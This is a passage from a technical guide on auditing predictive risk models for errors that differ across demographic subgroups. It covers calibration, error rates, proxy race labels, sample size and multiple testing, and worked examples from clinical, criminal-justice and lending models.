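AUC and overall calibration can also miss subgroup errors in real models. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) compared several models of patient mortality. The models had similar AUCs, between about 0.78 and 0.82, and generally good overall calibration, but their errors differed meaningfully across subgroups.

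A separate AUC for each group can be higher for the group whose predictions are worse calibrated. Flores and colleagues examined an intensive-care mortality score on a public set of US hospital records. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the predicted risks were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to generalise from, since about 10% of patients were African American and about 10% died.

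### The overall calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the average outcome at each predicted value. If the model is right on average at every value, the curve is a diagonal line. The two-group example passed this pooled check. The best possible group-blind model always passes it, however large the error gap between groups, because it predicts the average outcome among people with the same inputs.

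Analysts often adjust a model's scores until the overall calibration curve is straight. This adjustment gives everyone with the same original score the same new score, so it cannot separate two groups whose errors cancel at that score.

Modenesi and colleagues give an example using synthetic records modelled on those of a US algorithm that selects patients for extra care. They converted the algorithm's score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, using a curve fitted to separate data. In the audit sample, the average prediction was 1.35 conditions and the actual average was 1.36. Yet the mean error (predicted minus actual) was 0.65 conditions lower for Black patients than for white patients. This gap probably arose mainly because the algorithm had been built to predict cost, and Black patients had lower costs at the same level of illness, rather than because an input was missing.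 In a model trained to predict illness instead, the gap was 0.13 conditions.

### Error rates when every prediction is right

Many audits turn predictions into decisions and compare the mistakes across groups. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the event whom the model flags. The *true positive rate* is the share of people with the event whom it flags. The *hit rate* is the share of flagged people who have the event. All three can differ between groups even if every predicted probability is correct.

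Suppose a hospital's model gives each patient's true risk of readmission, which is 10%, 50% or 90%, and the hospital flags patients whose risk is at least 50%. Each group has 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 10%, 50% and 90% risk | 200, 400, 400 | 600, 300, 100 |
| Readmission rate | 58% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 240 of 420 (57%) | 160 of 700 (23%) |
| True positive rate | 560 of 580 (97%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
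| Hit rate | 560 of 800 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

Both group mean errors are zero, and the model is calibrated within both groups. An auditor might still conclude from false positive rates that the hospital flags group A too readily, or from hit rates that it flags group B too readily, since group B's flagged patients are less often readmitted. Either conclusion would be wrong, because the gaps in these rates come from differences between the groups' patients rather than errors in the predictions.

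An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so it depends on how risk is distributed in each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, avoid comparing default rates among approved borrowers for the same reason. A lender that estimated every risk perfectly and applied one threshold would still see different default rates in groups with different distributions of risk.

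The best-known dispute over these measures is about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested. The news organisation ProPublica called it biased against Black defendants because its error rates differed by race. Its makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for either race. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) supported both descriptions of the scores. It found COMPAS approximately calibrated by race but with unequal false positive and false negative rates, and explained why the two occurred together. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all.

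### What to expect from the best possible model

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that when data are plentiful, accurate and representative, the best possible model's performance in each group depends on how the groups differ. The table gives their results for the best group-blind model, where "no" means the property is not guaranteed.

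| How the groups differ | Calibrated within groups? | Same true and false positive rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs differ, but the same inputs mean the same risk | Yes | No |
| Inputs are alike, but an unrecorded cause makes risk differ at the same inputs | No | No |
| The event is more common in one group, but looks the same in both | No | Yes |
| The event is equally common, but looks different in each group | No | No |

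The second row describes an omitted variable like the one in the two-group example. In a real case from Corbett-Davies and Goel, women are usually less likely to be violent again than men with similar criminal records, so a score that leaves out gender overestimates women's risk. The best group-aware model is calibrated within groups in all four rows, but it isn't guaranteed equal error rates in any of them. Even a model that can't be improved will therefore normally perform unequally across groups.

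Pfohl and colleagues tested these results on simulated data, training tree-based models on 50,000 people and evaluating them on another 20,000. Group-aware models were calibrated in every setting. Group-blind models were miscalibrated by group wherever group membership added information about the outcome, except in one setting where the inputs almost identified the group and the two kinds of model gave similar results.

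The simulation for the third row is a good test of error rates as an audit measure. Two groups of equal size have event rates of 50% and 10%. In both groups, a single input averages +1 among people with the event and −1 among people without it, with a standard deviation of 1. These settings are simple enough that we can work out what the best models would do if they flagged people with a predicted risk of 50% or higher.

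| | Best group-blind model | Best group-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, 50% group | −9.5 points | 0 |
| Mean error, 10% group | +9.5 points | 0 |
| True positive rates (50% group, 10% group) | 72%, 72% | 84%, 46% |
| False positive rates (50% group, 10% group) | 8%, 8% | 16%, 2% |
| Mean squared error | 0.099 | 0.083 |

An auditor who compared only error rates would pass the group-blind model, which has an error gap of 19 percentage points, and reject the group-aware model, which has no gap.

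Pfohl and colleagues also used census survey records from California to predict whether a worker earned more than 50,000 dollars a year (about 950,000 people) and, in a separate task, whether someone on a low income had public health insurance (about 730,000). Miscalibration by race and ethnicity was fairly small in both tasks. For income, it appeared in only one group, a combined category of 8,910 people. For insurance, it appeared in nearly all groups, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly all of them.

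Base rates were a misleading guide here. They varied more between groups for income, where the share earning over 50,000 dollars ranged from 20% of Hispanic workers to 50% of white workers, than for insurance, where the range was 29% to 51%. But the recorded inputs for income, which include education, occupation and hours worked, accounted for more of the differences in performance between groups than the inputs for insurance did.

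Pfohl and colleagues check whether inputs explain a difference in performance by reweighting the whole population so that its inputs match those of one group. If the model performs the same on the reweighted population as on the group, the inputs account for the difference. They warn that a poor model can also pass this check, because the comparison does not separate unavoidable errors from errors caused by bad fitting.

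### How calibration and error rates constrain each other

Elzayn and Goldin derive an equation connecting the two kinds of measure. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes and to scores whose overall calibration curve is perfect. *Miscalibration* compares the groups' outcomes among people with the same score. *Imbalance* compares the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, so it is closely related to differences in true and false positive rates. Both are weighted averages that give more weight to scores or outcomes where there are many people from both groups. The equation is

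$$\text{miscalibration} + \text{imbalance} = \text{MSE} \times \big(P(A \mid \text{event}) - P(A \mid \text{no event})\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and the last factor is group A's share of people with the event minus its share of people without it. A step in the proof implies that miscalibration equals $-p(1-p)$ times the error gap, so an auditor can calculate it directly from the group mean errors.

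To check this with the simulated groups, let group A be the group with the 50% event rate. It makes up 83.3% of people with the event and 35.7% of people without it, a difference of 0.476. For the group-blind model, the right-hand side is $0.0993 \times 0.476 = 0.047$. The error gap is −0.189, so miscalibration is $0.25 \times 0.189 = 0.047$ and imbalance is zero. For the group-aware model, the right-hand side is 0.039, all of it imbalance. Among people who go on to have the event, the group-aware model's average predicted risk is 78% in one group and 47% in the other, even though the model is calibrated in both.

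If the event rates differ and the model is imperfect, the right-hand side cannot be zero, so miscalibration and imbalance cannot both be zero. That result was already known, but the equation also gives the size of the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget" and conclude that a more accurate model must have less total unfairness.

That conclusion requires caution because the terms can have opposite signs and cancel. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have an event rate of 50%, which makes the right-hand side zero. In group A, 600 people have a score of 70%, and 400 of them have the event; the other 400 people have a score of 30%, and 100 of them have the event. In group B, 400 people have a score of 70%, and 300 of them have the event; the other 600 have a score of 30%, and 200 of them have the event. The pooled event rates are exactly 70% and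 30%, so the overall calibration curve is perfect. But the model over-predicts by 4 percentage points for group A and under-predicts by 4 for group B. Miscalibration is −0.02 and imbalance is +0.02. The total can therefore be zero when both problems are present, and it can fall without the error gap shrinking.

The link with accuracy also fails when outcomes are quantities, such as grades. The total then depends on whether a group is concentrated at the outcome levels where the model errs most, so a more accurate model can have a larger total. Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect model with no miscalibration and no imbalance, even though the groups' average outcomes differ.

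They tested the equation on COMPAS and three other datasets, adding inputs one at a time to four kinds of model. The totals closely matched the predicted values. Because the equation is true by algebra, this mainly shows that the estimates work in samples of ordinary size. The split between the total's parts is more informative. As inputs were added, the total fell roughly steadily, but the shares of miscalibration and imbalance shifted and sometimes changed sign. An auditor therefore has to measure the error gap itself and can't infer it from a model's accuracy.

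Calibration within groups and equal error rates conflict when both are required of the same score. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a score can be calibrated within groups while a high-or-low label based on it has equal error rates across groups. Its method achieved both by altering the COMPAS scores.

### What to compute

An auditor should start with the signed mean error for each group and its confidence interval. The mean error is in the units of the outcome, requires no threshold, and shows which groups the model over-predicts for.

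Many audits instead report a summary such as the expected calibration error, which sorts people into bins by predicted risk and averages the size of the error in each bin. This measure discards the sign of each error and tends to be too large in small groups. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) explain in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* that chance moves each bin's estimate up or down, and both movements count as error once the sign is gone. Suppose a model is perfect and everyone's risk is about 10%. With ten equal bins, chance alone would produce an expected calibration error of about 5 percentage points in a group of 200 people and about half a point in a group of 20,000, so the smaller group would appear to get much worse predictions.

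The next step is to plot a calibration curve for each group, because errors can also cancel within a group. In this example, the groups are the same size, and each is split evenly between the two predictions.

| Predicted risk | Actual rate, group A | Actual rate, group B | Actual rate, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| 40% | 35% | 45% | 40% |

The overall calibration curve is perfect and the mean error in each group is zero, but among people with a predicted risk of 10%, those in group A have three times the actual risk of those in group B. This can happen when an input predicts the outcome better in one group than in the other, which Corbett-Davies and Goel call a problem of subgroup validity.

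The curves can also help when the mean error isn't zero, by showing whether the error is the same throughout or concentrated near a decision threshold. An average over bins may hide one region with large errors, so *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, also reports the largest error in any bin. The auditor should always sort people by predicted value, not by actual outcome. Even when an imperfect model is right on average at every predicted value, its predictions will tend to look too low for people with high outcomes.

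Error rates are still worth reporting, because a calibrated model can treat a group badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that bases its risk estimates only on the applicant's neighbourhood. Suppose 20% of applicants default in the south of a city and 5% in the north, whichever group they belong to, and the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, 800 in group B and 200 in group A live in the south. The score is calibrated within both groups, but the bank refuses 640 of the 830 applicants in group B who would have repaid (77%), and only 160 of the 920 in group A (17%).

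Income and credit history could distinguish many of these applicants from one another. Leaving them out causes no error gap here because the groups have the same default rate within each neighbourhood. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that designers can produce such a score either on purpose or by neglecting important predictors through inexperience.

The two groups' overall default rates also differ, at 8% and 17%, so the error rates alone don't prove that the score is too coarse, but they do give the auditor a reason to ask whether better information would let the bank approve some of the people it now refuses. Reporting each group's base rate and the number of people behind each figure makes the error rates easier to compare. *KAISEN* points out that a true positive rate depends only on people who had the event. In a group of 500 patients with an event rate of 8%, that is 40 people.

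## Carrying out the audit

An auditor can find an error gap using only the model's predictions for a set of people, their actual outcomes and their group memberships. The order of the steps matters because some choices, such as which groups to compare, protect against false findings only if the auditor makes them before seeing any results.

### Step 1: Fix the outcome, the population and the smallest error that matters

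The audit should use the outcome the decision-maker cares about, such as illness rather than spending. An audit compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it cannot detect a fault in the outcomes themselves, as Modenesi and colleagues point out. The care-management algorithm mentioned earlier predicted cost and was roughly calibrated for it in both racial groups, so an audit against cost would have found nothing wrong.

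The audit population should be the people on whom the organisation will use the model. Readily available records often cover only some of them. A lender, for example, learns who defaults only among the applicants it approves.

The auditor has to judge the smallest error that matters for the decision, in the units of the outcome. Modenesi and colleagues chose 0.25 and 0.5 chronic conditions for the care-management data, and 2 and 5 percentage points for two chest X-ray models. Without this threshold, an auditor with a huge sample will report trivial errors as findings, and one with a small sample may treat a serious error as noise.

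It helps to write these choices down and date them. Modenesi and colleagues committed to a written protocol before reading any outcomes in their audit samples. In an audit of an intensive-care score, they added one analysis after reading the data and label its results exploratory.

### Step 2: Use data the model has not seen

A flexible model partly memorises its training data, so the gap measured on that data can be half its true size or less, as in the earlier random forest simulation. The audit should therefore use data from people whose records were not used to fit the model.

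When one person contributes several records, they should all be on the same side of the split. The chest X-ray collection has up to 184 images per patient. A trial run with random labels gave intervals that were too narrow, so Modenesi and colleagues audited only each patient's first image.

An auditor with data from many hospitals must also choose whether to hold out whole hospitals or individual stays. Holding out hospitals tests how the model will do at a new hospital, while holding out stays tests how it will do for future patients at the same ones. The first test is stricter, but it can leave more patients in sets too small to test. In simulations on real intensive-care records, about 70% of the patients with a planted error fell into such sets when whole hospitals were held out, compared with 13% when stays were.

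### Step 3: Name the groups and their intersections

The auditor should list the groups before looking at any errors, and include intersections such as older women or uninsured Black patients. Errors can cancel between the men and women of one racial group, just as they can between racial groups.

Groups quickly become small when they are defined by several variables at once. The clinical benchmark in *KAISEN* divides its held-out patients into 78 subgroups. The median subgroup has 308 patients, 54 have fewer than 500, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, has 30. If 8% of patients have the event, a group of 30 will contain two or three events on average.

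*KAISEN* estimates that an auditor needs about 8,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in true positive rates. Its simulations give only a 73% chance at that size, so the number is probably nearer 9,500. Detecting a difference in mean error takes far fewer patients, because every patient counts towards the mean, not just those who had the event. With an event rate of 8%, about 460 patients per group would be enough to detect a five-point gap in mean error, which is still more than the median subgroup has.

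*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compares how well two clinical models rank patients in different subgroups, found the same sharp loss of statistical power as subgroups became more specific. It also found that standard intervals contained the true value too rarely in very small subgroups. A significant result from a very small subgroup therefore needs as much caution as a null result.

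### When the group labels are missing

Many organisations do not know the race of the people they score. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bars lenders from collecting it for loans other than mortgages. Regulators and companies often infer it from surname and address instead, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For each race $r$, let $u_r$ be the proportion of people with a given surname who belong to that race, according to census tables. Let $v_r$ be the proportion of the country's members of that race who live in a given area. Someone with that surname and address then belongs to race $r$ with an estimated probability of

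$$\frac{u_r v_r}{\sum_k u_k v_k},$$

where the sum covers every race. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. Suppose also that the person's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black residents of the country and 1 in every 10,000 white residents. The probability that the person is Black is then $0.3 \times 4 / (0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 1)$, or 63%.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often false because relatives who share a surname may live near one another. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) lists age-related loss of accuracy and narrow racial categories among the method's other known limits.

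Even fairly accurate labels can distort a gap. Take 1,000 people from the two-group example, 200 in group A and 800 in group B, and suppose the method mislabels 40 members of each group. The labels are right for 92% of people. If the mislabelled people have the same average error as the rest of their true group, the mean error among people labelled A is

$$\frac{160 \times (-3.2) + 40 \times 0.8}{200} = -2.4,$$

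and among people labelled B it is +0.6. The measured gap is −3 instead of −4. With two groups, this kind of mislabelling multiplies the gap by the share of true A members among people labelled A minus their share among people labelled B, which here is $0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75$.

The measured gap can also be too large, because an address may be related to both the label and the error. Suppose the 40 members of group B labelled A live in group A's neighbourhoods and have group A's average error of −3.2, while the 40 members of group A labelled B have an average error of +0.8. If the true group averages are unchanged, people labelled A have a mean error of −4 and people labelled B have a mean error of +1. The measured gap is then −5, although the labels are as accurate as before. If an auditor measures a gap of −4 with labels of this accuracy, the true gap could therefore be −5.3 or −3.2.

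Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in a study of car-insurance prices for 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They assigned each voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than white voters' when race was self-reported. Mixing the groups through mislabelling would alone have cut this difference to $1.71. But when race was inferred from names and addresses, the difference rose to $3.42, because both the labelling errors and the premiums varied by neighbourhood. For Hispanic voters, the inferred labels made the difference slightly too small. These premiums could differ by race only through postcode, age and sex, so the data may show more inflation than an audit of individual prices would.

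About 74% of the people labelled Black had described themselves as Black, which Xin and colleagues call relatively high accuracy. That figure alone could make the labels seem better than they were, because the paper's counts also imply that the method labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black.

*De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) recommends counting each person towards every group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it, rather than assigning everyone to their most likely group. The result is still biased if errors in these probabilities are related to the outcomes and predictions, so the auditor recalculates the disparity under a range of assumed errors and reports all the results. The paper develops this method for measures such as the false negative rate, but the reasoning also applies to mean errors. Asking a random subsample of people for their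 race, where the law allows it, would be better still, because the auditor could then measure the errors in the probabilities instead of assuming them.

### Step 4: Calculate each group's mean error and the gap, with intervals

If the errors of a group's $n$ members in the audit sample have a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% interval for the group's mean error is approximately the sample average plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$. In the two-group example, $s$ is again 12 in both groups. A random sample of 500 people will contain about 100 members of group A. If their average error equals the true value, the auditor will report −3.2 ± 2.4, which excludes zero. A random sample of 125 people will contain about 25 members of group A, and the same average will have a margin of ± 4.7, so the interval will include zero.

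| Members of A in the audit | 95% interval for A's mean error | Chance of detecting an error of −3.2 | Error size with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −7.9 to +1.5 | 27% | 6.7 |
| 100 | −5.6 to −0.8 | 76% | 3.4 |
| 400 | −4.4 to −2.0 | over 99% | 1.7 |

The interval in the first row does not show that the model treats the groups alike, because a true error of −6.4 would be as consistent with the data as a true error of zero. Audit reports often describe such a result as "no significant difference", which readers take to mean equal treatment. With only 25 members of group A, an auditor would fail to detect the actual error about three times in four. In the remaining cases the estimate would exaggerate the error, since only an estimate larger than 4.7 in absolute value is significant.

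The auditor can conclude that a group has no important error only if the whole interval lies within the range of acceptable errors. Suppose that range is −2 to +2. Even if group A's true mean error were exactly zero, the auditor would need about 380 of its members for an 80% chance of an interval within that range.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap has a half-width of $1.96\sqrt{s^2/n_A + s^2/n_B}$. With 100 members of group A and 400 of group B, the gap is −4 ± 2.6. Group B's mean error is +0.8 ± 1.2, so an auditor who only tested each group against zero would report a problem in group A and none in group B. The overall mean error, 0 ± 1.1, has the narrowest interval but hides the difference between the groups.

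If the auditor can choose whom to sample, taking 250 people from each group narrows the interval for the gap to ± 2.1 with the same total sample of 500. To get the overall mean error, the auditor must then weight each group's mean error by the group's share of the population.

These formulas assume that people's errors are independent. Suppose the 100 members of group A come from ten hospitals, ten from each, and that a tenth of the variance in their errors is shared within hospitals. The interval then widens by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.1} = 1.38$, to ± 3.2, and just reaches zero. Biswas (2026) faced an extreme version of this problem in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, which audits a detector of faked videos using thousands of frames that show only 70 people. Biswas calculated the intervals by resampling people, keeping all of each person's frames together, instead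 of resampling individual frames.

### Step 5: Correct for testing many groups

If a model has no error in any group and an auditor runs 20 independent tests, one per group, at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the two-group example with 100 members of group A, correcting for 20 tests widens the interval from ± 2.4 to ± 3.6, and the error of −3.2 is no longer significant. Adding groups to the list therefore makes it harder to detect errors in the groups already on it. A short list of main comparisons, with the others marked as secondary, preserves more power. The correction fails if the auditor leaves out tests they ran but did not report.

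Modenesi and colleagues use a less conservative correction than Bonferroni's. They simulate how large the most extreme result across all the tests would be if every true error were zero, and they flag only estimates that exceed this level. The threshold can be lower because estimates for overlapping groups tend to move together.

### Step 6: Search for groups nobody named

A list of groups will miss any group that nobody thought of. Two definitions from machine learning describe what a thorough search would have to establish. Each starts from a chosen family of rules for picking out subgroups, such as all combinations of up to three recorded attributes. A model satisfies *multiaccuracy* if its mean error is near zero in every subgroup that these rules can pick out. It satisfies *multicalibration* if, in every such subgroup, the average outcome also matches the prediction at every predicted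 value. For a prediction $f$ and a subgroup $S$, the two conditions are

$$E[f - Y \mid S] \approx 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[f - Y \mid S, f = v] \approx 0 \text{ for every } v.$$

Developers often use these conditions as targets for correction algorithms, but an auditor can use them as tests. The earlier example with predicted risks of 10% and 40% satisfies multiaccuracy for groups A and B, since each group's mean error is zero, but not multicalibration, because the predictions in each group are off by 5 percentage points at both values.

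The choice of rules limits what the search can find. In the two-group example, the fitted line has a mean error of zero at every value of $X_1$, so it satisfies both conditions for every subgroup defined by $X_1$ alone. The search can detect the group errors only if the rules can also use group membership or another variable that the model did not receive. An auditor who suspects an omitted variable should include such variables in the search.

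### Pockets learned from the outcome

Modenesi and colleagues make the search manageable by testing a small number of *pockets*, which are sets of people whose features predict the outcome in similar ways. They use 40% of the data to train a model, if one is needed, 30% to form the pockets and 30% to test them, so no pocket is tested on the outcomes used to form it.

To form the pockets, the researchers train a random forest to predict the outcome, then measure how similar two people are by counting how many of its trees sort them into the same final branch. The trees split mostly on features that help prediction, so two people who differ only in an irrelevant feature usually count as similar. The researchers link each person to close matches and divide the resulting network into communities, which are the pockets. Because this method can blur an error that follows a single strong predictor,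 they also form a second set of pockets with a simpler clustering method that gives each feature its weight in a linear regression. Neither method groups people by race, sex or the audited model's errors, so an auditor can compare several models on the same pockets.

The auditor then places the people in the test sample into these fixed pockets and calculates two measures for each pocket. The mean error shows *where* the model is wrong, and the error gap between two groups shows *for whom* it is wrong. Together, these measures separate the two sources of a gap described earlier: a group may be concentrated in pockets where the model errs for everyone, or the model may make different errors for otherwise similar people. In the two-group example, every pocket formed from $X_1$ would have a mean error of about zero and a gap of about −4, so only the gap within pockets would reveal the missing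 variable.

Modenesi and colleagues tested the method by adding known errors to simulated predictions and checking which people it flagged. They scored it with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses affected people or flags unaffected ones. The table compares their combined audit, which uses both sets of pockets, with other ways of grouping people.

| Planted error | Scenarios | Better than every alternative | No clear difference | Worse than at least one |
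|---|---|---|---|---|
| For one demographic group | 17 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| For everyone in a region, smaller error | 15 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| For everyone in a region, larger error | 15 | 8 | 1 | 6 |

The method did well when errors cancelled overall. In three scenarios with opposite errors in two halves of a region, checking the overall mean error raised an alarm in at most 0.7% of runs. The method's pockets had F1 scores between 0.45 and 0.62 at the smaller error size.

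At the smaller error size, the pockets based on the outcome lost in three scenarios, each time to groupings learned from the model's own errors. In two of these scenarios, the error followed a feature unrelated to the outcome, so there was no reason to expect the pockets to separate people by that feature. The pockets scored 0.43 against 0.75 in one scenario and 0.07 against 0.17 in the other. In the third, risk was high at both ends of a feature's range but the model erred at only one end, and the pockets mixed affected people with unaffected ones (0.28 against 0.69). Groupings learned from the model's errors generally improved when the errors were larger, probably because larger errors are easier to learn.

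The false alarm rate was near or below the 5% target in most settings, but reached 9.1% for local errors when the people came from 150 units with correlated outcomes. The comparisons also favor the method more than the table suggests, because all the alternatives were groupings run inside the same audit procedure. Modenesi and colleagues say the results do not establish that the method is better than published search tools.

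They then applied the method to the synthetic care-management records, which cover 48,784 patient-years. The score had almost no overall error but a gap of 0.65 conditions between Black and white patients, and it was wrong in all five main pockets. It under-predicted by 0.78 conditions in a pocket of patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, which held a third of the patient-years. It over-predicted by between 0.19 and 0.72 conditions in the four healthier pockets. The second set of pockets isolated the sickest 3% of patient-years, for which the score predicted 4.3 conditions and the actual average was 7.7.

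Both explanations for a group difference applied. The hypertension pocket, where the score under-predicted for both groups, held 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of white ones. Within that pocket, the mean error was also 0.61 conditions lower for Black patients than for white patients. By a rough calculation from these figures, the concentration of Black patients in the hypertension pocket accounts for about 0.2 of the overall gap of 0.65, and gaps within pockets account for the rest. Correcting the predictions by pocket, without regard to race, would therefore leave most of the gap. Because the data are synthetic, these numbers describe the released dataset and not the original patients.

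The audit also found a gap between women and men that a check by race alone would have missed. A model trained on cost over-predicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, and the gap was significant in every main pocket. The chest X-ray models had offsetting errors too. Their overall mean errors were at most 0.1 percentage points, but the models under-predicted by 23 to 28 points in a pocket with 3% of the images and over-predicted by 5 to 8 points in one with 4%.

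### Testing whether any miscalibrated group exists

An auditor with less data can ask a simpler question, which is whether the model is miscalibrated for any subgroup at all. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a single test for this, called a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test. The auditor uses part of the data to train several models that predict the audited model's errors, then sorts the remaining people from the largest predicted error to the smallest. Next, the auditor adds up the actual errors along this list, after allowing for a tolerance and weighting them by the predicted errors. If a badly predicted subgroup exists, the running total climbs through that part of the list and then flattens or falls. The test compares the running total's peak with the peaks in simulated data where the model is right to within the tolerance.

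Feng and colleagues tried the test on a model of one-year mortality at a San Francisco hospital, with a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points and audit samples of 4,000 to 8,000 patients. The test's detection rate for under-predicted risk reached 100% across repeated samples. They used follow-up plots to trace the problem to patients under 60 with predicted risks above 40%.

The test learns from the audited model's own errors, so it can find problems unrelated to the outcome, which outcome-based pockets tend to miss. However, the auditor must repeat the learning for each model, and the test gives a yes or no rather than an estimate of each group's error. To find out who is affected, the auditor shuffles one feature at a time and measures how far the peak drops.

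In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) applied the test to the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma-detection contest, using 10,982 images from the contest and 603 from a New York cancer centre. They found over-prediction and under-prediction in both datasets, and age was the most important feature apart from the prediction itself. But they set the tolerance to zero, so these results show only that some patients' predicted risks were not exactly right, which is true of almost any model if the sample is large enough.

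The winning entry combined many neural networks, and Dominique and colleagues also tested two of them separately. On the contest images, age was a leading factor in over-prediction for the network that received only images, but not for the one that also received details such as the patient's age and sex. An omitted variable could produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two networks, and age was a leading factor for both on the New York images.

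### When the gap comes from the software

Biswas's audit of the fake-video detector first found significant differences in calibration by sex, age and skin appearance, but all of them disappeared when Biswas corrected a fault in the software. The software calculated the expected calibration error by sorting the predictions and cutting the list into bins of equal size. It left tied predictions in the order of the data file, which listed real and fake frames separately.

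Suppose ten people all have a predicted risk of 50% and five of them have the event, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated. If the file lists the five people with the event first and the software splits them into two bins in that order, one bin has an event rate of 100% and the other 0%, and the reported calibration error is 50 percentage points. In the real data, a constant prediction that was off by 0.8 percentage points had a reported error of 26.8 points.

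After the correction, every interval for a difference between groups included zero. With only 70 people in the data, this is not evidence of equal calibration. The interval for the gap between the worst-calibrated age group and everyone together ran from −1.8 to +6.2 points, and Biswas says the sample lacked the power to detect gaps of the size that remained. Signed group mean errors avoid the fault that was corrected because they don't use bins. Auditors who do use bins can test their software on a constant prediction, for which they know the right answer.

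### Step 7: Report what the data could not test

In the two-group example with 25 members of group A, the report should give the number of people, the estimate of −3.2 and the interval from −7.9 to +1.5. It should also state that the audit had at least an 80% chance of detecting an error only if the error was 6.7 or larger. If errors of 2 matter, the report should conclude that the audit could not determine whether the model is acceptable for group A.

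A rule set in advance makes this reporting consistent. For yes-or-no outcomes, Modenesi and colleagues test a pocket only if each group they compare has at least 100 people, ten expected events and ten expected non-events there. The expected numbers come from the predictions, so the results cannot influence which pockets qualify. When the data come from hospitals, they also require at least 15 hospitals, with none supplying more than 20% of the people. In the intensive-care audit, these rules excluded every comparison of Hispanic with white patients, as well as a pocket of neurological patients because one hospital supplied too many of them. Of the women's images in the main pockets of the chest X-ray audit, 53% were in pockets where the researchers could not compare the sexes. They publish these shares next to the results, along with the share of people in pockets where the interval excludes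 an error of a stated size.

The melanoma study shows what can go wrong without such a rule. Only the New York images came with skin types, which run from one (lightest) to six (darkest). Of the 603 images, 22 showed type four, including three with melanomas, and none showed types five or six. Dominique and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and limit their comparison of rankings by skin type to the two lightest. Yet they describe the model as well calibrated by skin type because skin type did not stand out in the CUSUM test. With almost no data on darker skin, the test could hardly have detected a problem there.

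The report should also cover missing labels, because people who decline to give their race or sex may differ from people who give it. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares the change in results caused by missing labels with the change between repeated runs on complete data. Without this baseline, a reader can't tell whether a changed conclusion comes from the missing labels or from ordinary variation between runs.

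### Step 8: Repeat the audit when the population changes

An auditor can calculate how much a change in the mix of groups would move the overall mean error if each group's mean error stayed the same. In the two-group example, the overall mean error is $0.8 - 4p$, where $p$ is group A's share of the population, so it should be −0.6 if that share rises from 20% to 35%. An observed value close to −0.6 suggests that only the mix has changed, while a clearly different value suggests that something within the groups has changed too. Either way, a new audit should estimate each group's error again, because changes within the two groups can offset each other.

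A change in the mix can also make a group large enough to test properly for the first time. For example, a group with 25 people in one audit may have 100 in the next.

Repeated audits raise the multiple-testing problem again. If nothing is wrong and an auditor runs a separate test at the 5% level every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. The auditor should therefore limit the chance of a false alarm across the whole series of audits. If developers use one audit's data to adjust the model, those data become training data, so the next audit needs data from new people.

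## Two audits with numbers: kidney function and personal loans

Researchers have audited equations for kidney function and a US lender's model of default risk in enough detail to compare the results with the derivation. In both cases, a group-blind model's predictions were too low for Black people. An underestimate makes a patient's kidneys look weaker than they are, whereas it makes a borrower's loan look safer than it is and leads to a lower interest rate.

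### Why kidney equations had a race term

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Doctors report it in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface area, and the kidney figures below use these units unless they are percentages. A GFR of 90 or more is normal, and one that stays below 60 is a criterion for chronic kidney disease.

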